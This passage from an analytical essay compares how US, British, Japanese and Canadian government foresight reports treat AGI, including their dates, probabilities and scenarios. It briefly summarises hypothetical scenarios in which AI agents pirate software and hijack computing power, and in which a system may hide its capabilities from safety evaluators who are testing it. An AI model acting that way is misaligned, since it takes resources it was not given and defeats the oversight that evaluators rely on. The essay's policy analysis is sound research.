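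The other passages on AI are about narrow systems and who controls them. At least 74 countries had adopted AI-enabled surveillance by 2018, and the Council expected authoritarian governments to exploit the growing supply of data. Propagandists could use AI to tailor messages and adapt them almost in real time. A single terrorist with AI-guided vehicles might strike dozens of targets at once. The Council thought faster, algorithm-assisted decisions in war would raise the risk of miscalculation or unintended escalation. It classed norms on AI as in "early development" and doubted that states would easily agree on limits, partly because they would define the technology differently.

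### "Runaway AI" and the words "low-probability"

The National Intelligence Council ended the technology chapter with a paragraph on existential risks, meaning threats that could damage life on a global scale. It listed four "anthropomorphic" risks, presumably intending "anthropogenic", or caused by people: runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons and nuclear war. It called them "low-probability, high-impact events" that are hard to predict and costly to plan for, but thought that identifying them and planning early could provide some resilience.

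This is the only place where the Council attached anything like a likelihood to advanced AI. The likelihood is for "runaway AI", not AGI, which could arrive and stay under control. The Council did not connect the two or define "runaway AI". Its section on AI discusses bias, misuse, privacy and escalation, but not the possibility that people might lose control of a system.

Even with a definite figure for the risk of runaway AI, we would know little about how likely AGI is. If we assume for simplicity that only AGI could run away, the chance of runaway AI is the chance of AGI multiplied by the chance of losing control of it once it exists. A 5 percent risk could come from a 50 percent chance of AGI and a 10 percent chance of losing control, or from a 10 percent chance of AGI and a 50 percent chance of losing control. In the first case, society should prepare for AGI. In the second, the main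 concern should be whether anyone can control it.

The grammar suggests that "low-probability" describes the whole list, but the four events have little in common apart from their scale. States had been able to wage nuclear war for decades, and elsewhere in the report the National Intelligence Council judged that nuclear use was becoming more likely. Runaway AI would need a technology whose emergence the Council had just called unclear. It is hard to see how analysts could know that AGI's dangers are improbable if they find those dangers difficult to forecast and are unsure whether AGI will emerge at all. "Low-probability, high-impact" is a stock phrase in risk planning, and here it probably means only "unlikely, but worth a plan". Because it comes with no number or time window, it is a weak estimate of the chance of losing control of AI, and it is not an estimate of the chance that AGI will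 emerge.

### AI in the five scenarios

The National Intelligence Council used three questions to shape its *Scenarios for 2040*, according to the introduction: how severe global challenges become, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritise. None of these is about technology, so AI could add detail to a scenario, but the method was unlikely to produce a scenario about AI.

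AI matters most in the National Intelligence Council's scenario "Renaissance of Democracies". After the success of the COVID-19 vaccines, research institutes, governments and companies in rich democracies coordinate their work on AI, biotechnology and other fields. Ten years of advances raise productivity and start an economic boom. The boom pays for better public services, which restore trust in government. By the mid-2030s the United States and its allies lead the world in AI and five other technologies. China and Russia fall behind because repression stifles innovation and drives scientists abroad.

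The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, observed in April 2021 that the scenario contained many assumptions, some of them undefended or even unstated. It doubted that open societies would always have better technology, and pointed to Russia's progress in robotics. It also noted that American immigration rules made it hard for foreign AI specialists to stay, which is hard to reconcile with the scenario's account of the world's talent moving to the United States. The scenario also assumes that ten years of breakthroughs in AI would make democracies richer without changing anything in them beyond recognition.

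"Separate Silos" mentions AI in only one sentence. Trade and the internet have split into rival blocs, and advances in AI, energy technology and 3D printing help some states get by without imports. Innovation withers because countries can no longer attract foreign talent or collaborate across borders.

The remaining scenarios do not name AI at all:

- In "A World Adrift", rich countries stagnate, China dominates its region, and technology fails to solve the world's problems.
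- In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade freely while competing for technological dominance. Several ageing countries bring in guest workers to fill service jobs and track them with biometrics, so labour is still scarce. (AGI might not change that by itself, since many service jobs need a body.)
- In "Tragedy and Mobilization", a famine in the early 2030s sets off a global movement for environmental reform. The Council called this an "existential threat", and the technologies that help are mainly in energy, food and health.

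The Council wrote "Separate Silos" and "Tragedy and Mobilization" to depict more radical change than the other scenarios. It chose the collapse of globalisation and a famine as the causes, although the same report named runaway AI as an existential risk. The Council's analysis was more explicit about AGI in 2021 than in 2017, but AI had a larger part in the 2017 scenarios, above all in the nuclear crisis of "Orbits".

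*Global Trends 2040* rates level 2. The Council named AGI and described it in a clause, but did not include it in any scenario or give a date or probability for it.

### Who advised the Council, and a commission with a different view of history

The National Intelligence Council selected AI, biotechnology, and materials and manufacturing for close attention "after consultation with technology leaders", whom it does not name in the chapter. In its acknowledgements, the Council described three years of research that included workshops, simulations and assessments commissioned from organisations such as RAND and the Institute for the Future. It also exchanged ideas with foresight teams abroad, including Canada's Policy Horizons and the British centre that writes *Global Strategic Trends*.

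Some of the people the report thanked knew a good deal about AI. Jason Matheny, who commented on early drafts or outlines, had directed the intelligence agencies' research arm and had published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. James Manyika, who contributed a paper, workshop or presentation, led economic research at the consultancy McKinsey, including work on automation. The Council therefore had access to expertise on AI, but it did not match contributors to chapters, so it is unclear what advice it received about AGI. The technology chapter cites no survey of AI researchers, although the White House committee had cited one in 2016.

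Matheny also sat on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which published *The Final Report* in March 2021, the same month as *Global Trends 2040*. NSCAI's mandate was to recommend to the President and Congress how to advance AI for national security and defence, whereas the Council, which produces *Global Trends*, does not advocate policies.

NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* also disagrees with the Council about whether past technologies are a good guide to AI. It says that "no comfortable historical reference" captures AI's impact on national security. It denies that AI is a single breakthrough, like a stealth bomber, or that the race for it resembles the race to the moon, and it treats even electricity as an inadequate comparison. It acknowledges how much about AI "remains to be discovered". The Council had used electricity as a guide to how slowly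 AI would raise productivity, and earlier waves of innovation as its evidence that jobs would survive. If the summary is right, the Council's judgment that net job creation is "likely" rests on precedents that may not apply.

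## 2023 and 2024: two British approaches to the same question

*Global Trends 2040* came out twenty months before ChatGPT. By the autumn of 2023 language models were in everyday use, and Britain was about to host an international summit on the dangers of AI. Over the next twelve months the British government published two studies of the future in which AI matters. Science officials wrote one, which looks seven years ahead, and the armed forces' think tank wrote the other, *Global Strategic Trends: Out to 2055* (GST 7), which looks thirty-one years ahead. AGI features much more in the seven-year study, which is odd because AGI is more likely to arrive within a longer period.

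### A paper for the Bletchley summit

The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* came out in October 2023 as an annex to *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) wrote for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Staff in the office of the government's chief scientific adviser wrote the annex, which covers "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day.

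Between April and September 2023 they read the literature and consulted more than 50 experts. They thanked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Shane Legg, its Chief AGI Scientist. They also thanked the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, and many university researchers, some of whom study the ethics of AI and its place in society.

The paper's glossary defines AGI in the usual way. Experts consulted for the paper gave estimates of when it might arrive that ranged "from 2025 to 2070 to never". Several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years, between 2028 and 2033, while others thought it was not possible at all. The paper notes that these experts were not a representative sample. It also cites surveys from 2011 to 2022, whose estimates of when human-level AI would become 50 percent likely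 ranged from 2040 to 2068.

The experts disagreed about how AGI might be developed as well as when. Some expected that more computing power, data and money would keep producing new abilities in the existing type of model. Others thought this approach would run into limits and that AGI would need new designs and better hardware. The UK government listed four things that could make the existing approach falter: a shortage of computing power, an end to the gains from scale, a shortage of good training data, or disappointing demand.

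The paper warned that many of those who expected AGI soon had a commercial interest in it, since a reputation for powerful models attracts investors. That is a fair reason to discount the laboratories' dates. But most independent researchers could not see inside the models, and the paper acknowledged that people inside these companies may know more than outsiders about the next generation of models. It gave the whole range of dates without choosing among them.

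They had other reasons for not making their own forecast. They called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because it can miss what happens when people combine several AI systems, or how laws, workplace culture and public acceptance affect progress. It can also draw on too narrow a group of experts. They were willing to state odds on other questions about AI, so although these are good reasons for giving a wide range, they are weaker reasons for giving no forecast.

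The paper includes the Probability Yardstick at the back. It describes improvement in frontier models over the next few years as "almost certain" if developers keep their access to computing power, data, money and skills, and rates it "highly likely" that a few companies will continue to do most of the work. It uses no term from the yardstick for AGI, describing it only as "not inevitable", which is consistent with any probability below 100 percent.

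The yardstick also causes trouble in the executive summary, which says there is not enough evidence to rule out that future AI could pose an existential threat, but that many experts see this as "highly unlikely". On the yardstick, "highly unlikely" means about 10 to 20 percent. That would be an alarming chance of human extinction or the collapse of society, which is how the paper defines existential risk. Later, the paper says the same experts consider it a risk of "very low likelihood", which is presumably closer to the intended meaning. Neither statement specifies a time period.

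### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The authors also wrote five scenarios for 2030, and a fuller account of them followed in the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2024). The office began with 27 uncertainties, grouped them into five, and imagined two extreme outcomes for each:

- capability: gradual improvement, or "Initial AGI"
- access: a few large companies in control, or open models that anyone can run
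- safety: safeguards that keep pace with the technology, or safeguards that lag behind
- use: AI embedded in daily life and business, or not
- global cooperation: high or low

Two outcomes for each of five uncertainties make 2⁵, or 32, combinations. The office checked each outcome against every other and threw out the combinations that seemed incoherent, which left 13. Experts then voted for a final five that were diverse and interesting. The office scored these from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty (5 for access means open, and 5 for safety means safe):

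| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Cooperation | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", the breakthrough comes from open-source developers, some of whom have left the big laboratories because they dislike the concentration of power there. In the late 2020s they link several narrow systems into agents that can plan, set themselves sub-goals and learn to use new software. The agents pirate software and hijack other people's computing power to finish their tasks. The big companies catch up within a few weeks, but by then anyone can have the tools, and by 2030 intelligence services find terrorist groups working on biological weapons.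 Academics use the same tools to develop vaccines and materials for storing energy.

In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", a shortage of data centres in 2025 pushes companies towards narrower systems that need less computing power. The systems do what their operators expect, so most users consider them safe. They drive vehicles and control robots, and put many people out of work in accounting, IT and transport. The public is angry about unemployment and poverty, and fewer people than in the early 2020s worry about existential risk from AGI.

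Progress is more modest in the "Wild West". Companies, start-ups and authoritarian states all sell AI. No single system is very powerful, but misuse is a widespread problem. Criminals clone voices and faces, fraud spreads, businesses lose trade secrets, and the authorities can't keep up. New digital businesses partly make up for the jobs that disappear in programming.

In "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge", the scenario about AGI, a large company releases a system that it calls AGI as 2030 approaches. People are sceptical, but the evidence seems to support the claim. The system can do almost any cognitive task without specific training, remembers over long periods, sets its own sub-goals and can control robots. Cautious tests suggest that it may also be able to improve itself. It passes the agreed safety checks, but the evaluators don't know how much this means, because the system may recognise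 that they are testing it and hide what it can do. Meanwhile, most people like their AI assistants, some employers have shortened the working week, and countries begin a new "dash for AI".

In "AI Disappoints", models still make factual errors in 2030 and need close supervision. Good training data runs short. Investors move on to fusion and quantum computing, some companies avoid mentioning that their products use AI, and safety researchers benefit from the slower pace.

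The Government Office for Science deliberately made all five scenarios unpleasant in some way. It left out any new action by the British government so that officials could test their own policies against each scenario, and it left out any largely favourable future because most of its experts thought that reaching one would require government action. The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaced the five with a new set in June 2026.

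### How likely the office thought AGI was

Two of the five scenarios score 5 for capability, the end of the scale that the Government Office for Science labelled "Initial AGI". "Knife's Edge" is the only scenario in which anyone calls a system AGI. The open-source agents in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" get the same score, although their makers assembled them from narrow parts and nobody claims they match people at most tasks.

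The voters chose the five scenarios for variety rather than likelihood, so the inclusion of AGI by 2030 in two of them does not mean the office put its chance at 40 percent. Some of the choices go against what the experts in the office's workshops expected. The experts thought slow progress would fit best with open access, because small developers would catch up, and with weak safety, but "AI Disappoints" combines slow progress with tight control and good safety. They also expected highly capable AI to be less safe, because safety work tends to lag, yet "Knife's Edge" scores 4 for safety.

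The office called its scenarios "plausible", and explained that its experts generally felt they could happen. Although this sets no minimum probability, ministers and planners can still use the fact that, in 2023, a group of specialists from industry, universities and government did not dismiss AGI within seven years.

The Government Office for Science came closer to giving a likelihood when it discussed superintelligence, which it defined as a system that outperforms every human at every task. That is a much higher bar than AGI. Its "wildcard" on superintelligence describes an AI system that rewrites itself again and again, each time becoming better at doing so. The office considered all its wildcards "possible, but not likely" by 2030, including one in which people grow less sociable because AI keeps them company, so the phrase is not a separate judgment about superintelligence. "Not likely"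 is also not a term on the yardstick, where "likely" starts at about 55 percent, so it could mean any probability below that.

Both documents reach level 3 on the explicitness scale because they name AGI, define it and include it in a scenario. They report other people's dates and odds for AGI without adopting any.

### Does it matter whether a system counts as AGI?

After several paragraphs on AGI, the UK government wrote that focusing on the concept "may not be productive". In its view, risk depends on what a model can do and how people use it, not on the breadth of its abilities. A model that far surpassed people at some tasks but lagged behind at others would hardly count as AGI, yet it could still be dangerous.

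The scenarios support this argument. Narrow systems cause mass unemployment in "AI Disrupts the Workforce", and mediocre ones cause a crime wave in the "Wild West". A government that waited for an AGI announcement would respond late in both cases. The argument also avoids a dispute over definitions, which the paper rightly treats as endless. That dispute appears in "Knife's Edge", where the company says it has AGI and the narrator never quite confirms it.

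But breadth creates risk too. The Government Office for Science found that the more general a system becomes, the harder it is to evaluate across everything people might use it for, and this is the central problem in "Knife's Edge". An evaluator can test a program that reads X-rays on X-rays, but cannot test a system that does almost any cognitive task on every such task. Breadth also affects jobs, because retraining helps much less if the same system can do the new job. Breadth is even part of the definition of frontier AI, which requires a model to perform "a wide variety of tasks".

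The label "AGI" can also have its own effects. In "Knife's Edge", the arrival of a system that people believe to be AGI makes the public aware of existential risks and starts a race among countries and companies. Governments might react similarly to a false claim of AGI if enough of them believed it.

The argument is strongest as advice about what to measure. The paper lists better memory, planning, reasoning and accuracy, more autonomy, a better grasp of the physical world, and some capacity for self-improvement as abilities that future systems would need to become more general. According to the paper, most definitions of AGI would require these abilities. It also lists autonomy and self-improvement among the abilities that could raise existential risk. Officials who tracked all these abilities would be tracking most of what matters about AGI without having to use the term.

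The argument does not remove the need for estimates. Even if the word AGI is too vague to forecast, someone can still ask when a model will be able to work for a week without supervision, or improve its own training. The paper's shift from AGI to capabilities gave officials better questions, but the paper reported "no consensus" on when such abilities might emerge and offered no dates.

### GST 7 and the AI that writes itself

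The UK Ministry of Defence published GST 7 in September 2024. The section on AI takes up about four of its 456 pages. The ministry's researchers produced more than 60 papers for the report and made engagement visits, in person or online, to 40 countries. They also used AI to review the literature and tested large language models, with people checking the results.

Much of the section is about AI that already existed. The ministry thought the number of devices that run AI without a cloud connection could triple by 2030, and it discussed smart clothing and contact lenses. It described how biased data misleads algorithms. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, some programs rated chest X-rays as more serious when the patient was lying down, because the sickest patients in the training data had been lying down. The ministry expected generative AI to raise productivity while reducing the need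 for employees, and it worried about deepfakes in elections.

Only one forecast has both a likelihood and a date. The ministry thought it "likely" that AI would surpass a human on image-based tasks by 2030. If "likely" has its yardstick meaning, the chance is 55 to 75 percent, and a similar sentence about AGI would reach level 5. The forecast is strange because the Government Office for Science had already published a chart in which AI systems pass the human benchmark in image recognition between 2015 and 2020. The ministry may have meant something harder, such as reasoning about what a picture shows, but it named no test. Its source was a July 2023 news story with a headline about GPT-3, a text model, matching college students at reasoning.

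The ministry came closest to discussing AGI when it looked further ahead. It wrote that generative AI able to "self-code or self-develop" was "not an implausible development" in the longer term. This double negative is not on the yardstick, so it lacks the kind of number Sherman Kent wanted analysts to attach to their words. The time frame is also vague, since "the longer term" could mean 2035 or 2055.

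The UK Ministry of Defence suggested that self-coding AI could transform the computer games industry and change how people interact with computers, leading to virtual holidays in space and jobs in virtual worlds. It also discussed devices that read brain signals, continuing an interest in brain implants that goes back to the 2007 edition. It imagined algorithms interpreting a person's thoughts before the person is conscious of them.

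The science officials had considered self-improving AI a year earlier. In "Knife's Edge", signs that a system can improve its own code lead some researchers to fear the uncontrolled development of a superintelligence, with catastrophic consequences. The Ministry of Defence also thought self-improving AI possible, but connected it with video games rather than catastrophe.

Elsewhere in GST 7, the ministry took AI's military uses seriously. It expected countries with shrinking populations to turn to automated forces, and thought AI would speed up command decisions. Cheap AI analysis might give armed groups intelligence capabilities close to those of states, but faked images and biased algorithms would make that intelligence harder to trust. In a closing chapter on how states might rebuild trust, the ministry warned that unrestricted competition to develop AI could create risks with "far-reaching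 global consequences", and it proposed cooperation on safety. This warning is the most serious statement about advanced AI in GST 7, but the ministry did not explain what the risks were.

The terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not occur in the section on AI, the executive summary, the chapter on global drivers of change or the glossary. Their absence from the section on AI, where a planner would look, matters more than their absence from the glossary, which covers only abbreviations and organisations and has no entry for AI either. Level 0 is the better provisional rating for the ministry's treatment of AI, because the passage on self-developing AI does not refer to human-level ability across many tasks. A generous reader might treat self-developing AI as an allusion to AGI and award level 1.

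The chart of impact and uncertainty in GST 7 does not show what the UK Ministry of Defence thought of AGI. Its entry for AI is the trend towards societies and economies that are automated and dependent on AI, and people can depend heavily on a technology that is nowhere near human ability, as they do on satellite navigation. Alongside the chart, the ministry set out the "big questions" that remained uncertain. On technology, it asked whether computer chips would keep improving at their historical rate and how far the physical and virtual worlds would blur, but it did not ask whether machines might come to match people. It thought that how people adapt was perhaps more important than the technology itself.

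### Why two parts of one government differed

The reports' different purposes explain much of the difference in how they treat AGI. The summit paper was only about AI, and some of the companies at the centre of the debate were saying that they might soon build AGI, so the paper could hardly avoid the subject. The Ministry of Defence report had to cover nine regions of the world, five "shared spaces" such as the Arctic and the oceans, and topics ranging from fish stocks to cryptocurrency. Its five scenarios are about the balance of power between states. A few pages on AI was reasonable for a report of that kind, although the ministry could have mentioned AGI in a sentence.

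Because GST 7 looks further ahead, it should have covered AGI more fully than the 2023 document did. In the surveys that the UK government cited in 2023, estimates of the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not range from 2040 to 2068. The middle of that range is 2054, one year before GST 7's outlook ends. Of the two documents, only GST 7 covered the years in which many researchers expected AGI. A fuller assessment would also have been useful for defence planning. The UK Ministry of Defence described GST 7 as an important body of evidence for the government's Strategic Defence Review, and warships ordered after such a review can still be at sea thirty years later.

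Some of the difference comes from when the research took place. GST 7 lists 40 background papers, of which 36 date from 2022 or earlier. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so nearly all the papers were written before most people had used a language model. None of their titles mentions AI. Most of the sources in the section on AI are just as old, and the newest is from October 2023, eleven months before publication. The ministry still called Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google had dropped in February 2024. The science officials, by contrast, did all their research in six months of 2023, when AI was advancing fastest in public view.

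They also consulted different people. In GST 7, the UK Ministry of Defence thanked navies, defence ministries, weather scientists, Shell and three people at Microsoft, but no one from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. The list was sensible for a report on the whole world but thin on AI expertise. The ministry probably knew what its colleagues were doing, though, since GST 7 also thanks the Government Office for Science, and the summit paper thanks Ministry of Defence officials.

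The difference in method probably mattered most. The ministry built GST 7 on 22 trends "that can be observed today", and nobody could observe AGI in 2023. It could observe a trend in the use of AI, which it extended to 2055. The science officials began with what they did not know, starting with how capable AI might become, so they had to describe the top of the capability scale.

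## 2019 to 2026: dates and scores in Japanese, Canadian, NATO and European reports

In 2023, British science officials collected dates for AGI from experts and from published surveys but did not adopt any of them. Japan's government has asked experts since 1971 when they expect new technologies to arrive, and it publishes the years they give, including some for AGI. Canada's foresight office scores possible disruptions for likelihood, impact and timing, but these scores are not about AGI. In a speech in Brussels about the budget, the president of the European Commission named a year for human-like reasoning in AI.

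### How a Japanese survey arrives at a year

The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP), part of Japan's education and science ministry, runs a foresight survey about every five years to inform the government's research and innovation plans. The largest part of the survey is a Delphi survey of experts.

NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the preliminary results of the eleventh survey, describes how the survey was run. Seven panels with 74 members drew up 702 topics, each a short description of something that might exist by 2050. In February and March 2019, 6,697 people answered an online questionnaire about them. In May and June, 5,352 of those people answered the same questions again after seeing the first results.

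Respondents gave two dates for each topic:

- Technical realisation is the time when the technology works somewhere in the world, for example when a laboratory can see how to develop it.
- Social realisation is the time when people in Japan can use it as a product or service or, for topics that aren't technologies, when the necessary laws or social agreement exist.

Respondents chose from five-year periods, with "2025 or earlier" at one end and "2051 or later" at the other. They could also answer "already realised", "will not be realised" or "don't know". NISTEP then published the median as a single year. A published date such as 2036 is therefore more exact than the answers behind it, because respondents could choose only a period such as 2036 to 2040.

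The answers also vary a lot. For the survey's quantum technologies, the middle half of the answers usually spanned eight to twelve years. If the answers on AI were equally spread out around their median of 2036, only half of them fell between the early 2030s and the early 2040s.

The second round brings the answers closer together. Yokoo and Koshiba, in *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, studied its effect on the previous survey. The expected date shifted later by two or three years for about 20 percent of topics, and the spread of answers narrowed for around half. But between the rounds, respondents learned only what other respondents thought. That can lead someone to correct a careless answer, but it can also lead them to drop an unusual opinion that is correct. NISTEP's *第12回科学技術予測調査の概要* (2024), an overview of the twelfth survey, acknowledges that minority views and breakthroughs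 can get lost in this way. This is a serious weakness for AGI, because the people who expected it soon were a minority in 2019.

### The topics closest to AGI in 2019

The topic closest to AGI in the survey's information technology field describes a society in which AI has spread and can automate most tasks, so that about 30 percent of the working generation do not work. The median respondent expected this to be technically possible by 2032 and to happen in Japan by 2036. Among the field's 107 topics, only a quantum neural network had a later date for use in Japan.

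The table shows this topic alongside others on AI.

| Topic, shortened | Respondents | Technically possible | Realised in Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating text, images and sound that seem natural to people | 199 | 2027 | 2029 |
| Doing a secretary's work, including arranging meetings and writing reports | 152 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Dialogue that feels natural to people | 242 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Writing, debugging, verifying and testing software automatically | 115 | 2029 | 2032 |
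| Automating most tasks, so that about 30 percent of the working generation do not work | 104 | 2032 | 2036 |
| Agreement in society on how people and machines should live together | 77 | 2035 | 2035 |

AI that can automate most tasks is close to the usual definition of AGI, so the eleventh survey reaches level 4 on the explicitness scale, although it uses another name. The topic is badly designed, however. It combines two events that might not happen together, since AI might automate most tasks while people move to new ones, as the US National Intelligence Council thought likely in 2021. An expert who expected the automation in 2030 but never expected 30 percent of people to be out of work had no good way to answer. It's also unclear what it would mean for 30 percent of people not working to be "technically" realised somewhere in the world. And the threshold is lower than it sounds, because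 more than a fifth of Japanese people aged 15 to 64 already had no job in 2019.

NISTEP also asked how important each topic was to Japan for achieving a desirable society in thirty years, on a scale from −2 (very low) to +2 (very high). The topic on a workless society scored 0.46. The highest score in the field, 1.57, went to AI, robots and similar technology that would relieve the shortage of farm workers. The experts may have given the workless society a low score because they disliked it, rather than because they thought it trivial.

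The gap of four years between 2032 and 2036 is also surprisingly short, because it leaves employers, tax authorities and pension funds very little time to adjust to a change of this size. But the Japanese experts gave short gaps for almost everything. The longest in the field was six years, for everyday payments in cryptocurrency.

Their dates also cluster. For 84 of the 107 topics, the most common answer for technical realisation was 2026 to 2030. Some of this may be real agreement, but the dates would also cluster if many people treated "seven to eleven years away" as the default answer for anything promising that doesn't exist yet.

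### How good the dates have been

Several of the 2019 survey's dates for AI have already proved too late. The median respondent expected AI dialogue that feels natural to people to arrive in 2028, but ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (岸本 and 富澤, 2025), two of the institute's own researchers, wrote in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* that people can talk to ChatGPT so naturally that it feels like talking to a person. Their description nearly matches the wording of the 2019 topic, which makes the median date more than five years too late.

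Other topics look similar. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, described AI systems that could already generate photorealistic images and fluent speech, restructure an entire codebase on their own, or write a fully sourced analytical report within ten minutes. The 2019 medians for comparable abilities ran from 2027 to 2029.

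Subtracting a few years from the 2032 date as well seems reasonable for the first half of the topic, because automating most tasks depends on the same kind of progress that the experts underestimated. It's much less reasonable for the second half, because whether people stop working also depends on wages, law and what they want to do.

The survey's longer record looks better if timing is ignored. IFENG (2023), a Japanese research institute that reviewed topics from the surveys of the 1990s, reported that about two thirds of the topics in surveys up to 2010 had come true fully or in part. The reviewers searched for public evidence, sent a questionnaire to NISTEP's network of experts where the evidence was unclear, and settled the remaining cases in meetings. The figure includes any topic that had come true by the time of the review, so one that the experts expected in 2005 and that arrived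 in 2018 would still count as a success.

Panels also have to think of a topic before anyone can date it. Kishimoto and Tomizawa searched all the surveys since 1987 for "AI" or the Japanese term for artificial intelligence and found 122 topics. There were 13 in 1987 and 14 in 1992, including a workstation that would do a secretary's job. The number fell to 1 in 2005 and 0 in 2010, then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. The researchers link the peaks to waves of enthusiasm for AI that began around 1980 and 2010, allowing for a few years between choosing the topics and publishing them.

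The 2010 survey may have covered machine intelligence under other terms, which a keyword search would miss. But a government looking in it for expert views on "artificial intelligence" would have found none, just before the field's most productive decade. The panels chose questions that reflected prevailing opinion, and the Delphi method cannot correct that because respondents can only answer the questions they are given.

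### General-purpose AI in the twelfth survey

The twelfth survey was NISTEP's first after the release of ChatGPT. *第12回科学技術予測調査（デルファイ調査・第１回アンケート）へのご協力のお願い* (2024), the institute's invitation to experts, described about 836 topics in eight fields, looking ahead to 2055. The first round ran from 20 June to 31 July 2024, with a second planned for August and September. More than 4,700 experts took part, and NISTEP published the Delphi results in May 2025.

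This time the panels included AGI almost by name. Kishimoto and Tomizawa list one topic as general-purpose AI at or above the level of an expert, a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, which compare it with people in general. Another topic is measures to deal with the "singularity", which here means the emergence of AI that surpasses humans. Others include AI that forms hypotheses and proves them by experiment, and the use of AI to create jobs and halve working hours.

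The two researchers give each topic's importance on a scale of 0 to 100 but omit its year. Their figures for the 2019 topics match 25 × (score + 2), where "score" is the earlier rating from −2 to +2. A topic that everyone rated "high" would get 75, and one that everyone rated "neither high nor low" would get 50.

| Topic, shortened | Survey | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| Creating jobs and halving working hours with AI | 2025 | 86 |
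| General-purpose AI at or above expert level | 2025 | 79 |
| Measures to deal with the singularity | 2025 | 78 |
| AI that forms hypotheses and proves them by experiment | 2025 | 72 |
| AI automates most tasks and about 30 percent do not work | 2019 | 62 |

On average, Japanese experts rated the importance of both general-purpose AI and preparation for the singularity slightly above "high". They rated halving working hours higher than either. The same technology could produce a society in which everyone works half as much or the one described in the 2019 topic, in which 30 percent do not work at all.

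NISTEP asked when each topic, including general-purpose AI, would be realised, so its twelfth survey also reaches level 4. The survey has the same horizon as Britain's GST 7, whose section on AI does not mention AGI.

Neither Japanese survey reaches level 5, because a median date is not a probability and NISTEP did not ask respondents for one.

The institute separately collects ideas that a Delphi survey might obscure. Kuroki (黒木, 2025), in *第12回科学技術予測調査*, describes three questionnaires that the institute sent to its expert network between 2020 and 2023. From the second questionnaire on, experts could list the technologies they expected in their field and, separately, technologies of unknown feasibility that would greatly change scholarship, the economy or society if they succeeded. AGI would have fitted the second list well. The three questionnaires drew more than 2,300 answers, and AI interested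 many experts outside computer science as well.

The final report on the twelfth survey followed on 6 March 2026. According to the news article *融境・超境による共生 2050年の未来社会予測* (2026), it describes a 2050 society in which people live alongside nature, AI and robots as partners. This vision draws on the Delphi results, scenarios, and the futures that young people and other citizens said they wanted. It presents a society to aim for, without estimating the likelihood of achieving it.

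### Canada's scores for AI "running wild"

Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian federal government's foresight office, used published research, interviews and workshops to list 35 possible disruptions for *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024). It described each in the present tense, as if it had already happened. About 500 "stakeholders, colleagues, and foresight experts" from inside and outside the government then rated the disruptions in a survey. The office did not select respondents for their knowledge of AI.

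Respondents scored each disruption's likelihood and impact from 1 (low) to 5 (high) and chose how many years away it was, from 1 to "10+". Policy Horizons Canada plotted the averages and ranked the results. The table shows the disruption about AI and two others that involve it.

| Disruption | Overall rank | Likelihood rank | Impact rank | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 1 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
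| Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | outside the top ten | 6 |

The Canadian office uses "Artificial intelligence runs wild" to describe AI developing rapidly and spreading everywhere, while society can't keep up and people do not widely understand where and how others are using it. This description was arguably already accurate in 2024. The office's discussion covers privacy, copyright, bias, floods of fake content, attacks on infrastructure, and the energy and water that AI uses. It does not mention AGI or machines that match people, although a reader who saw only the title and ranking might think that Canadian officials expected a machine to escape human control by about 2030.

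This puts *Disruptions on the Horizon* at level 0, even though it gives a year and a likelihood score for an event with AI in its name. Policy Horizons Canada's later report, *Foresight on AI* (2025), sets out ten insights about how AI might develop. It warns that AI could advance too fast for decision makers to keep up, which is roughly the disruption that the earlier report placed six years away.

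### What the Canadian numbers can and cannot mean

The likelihood scores are ratings that can't be converted into percentages. A respondent who circled 4 might have meant 60 percent or 90 percent. Sherman Kent had the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility". Averaging the answers of 500 people hides this ambiguity, because a result such as 3.6 looks like a measurement of probability.

If the same people used the scale in the same way throughout, their scores show that they considered "AI runs wild" more likely than at least 25 other disruptions. That ranking could help an official decide what to read about next, but not how much to spend.

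Policy Horizons Canada reported that respondents, on average, expected none of the 35 disruptions within two years, and none in ten years or more. But averages on a scale from 1 to "10+" almost always land in the middle. For a disruption to average ten years, nearly everyone would have to choose the last option. If half the respondents thought a disruption was two years away and half thought it was at least ten, the average would be about six, a date nobody had given. Someone who expected a disruption in 2080 would also count as "10+", which pulls the average earlier and means the survey could not have shown that AGI was thirty years away, even if every respondent had believed it.

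The Canadian office also asked respondents to choose, for each of seven disruptions, two others that it would make more likely. The office found that six of the top-ranked disruptions, including the three in the table, were closely connected, and concluded that "the probability of these occurring is even greater".

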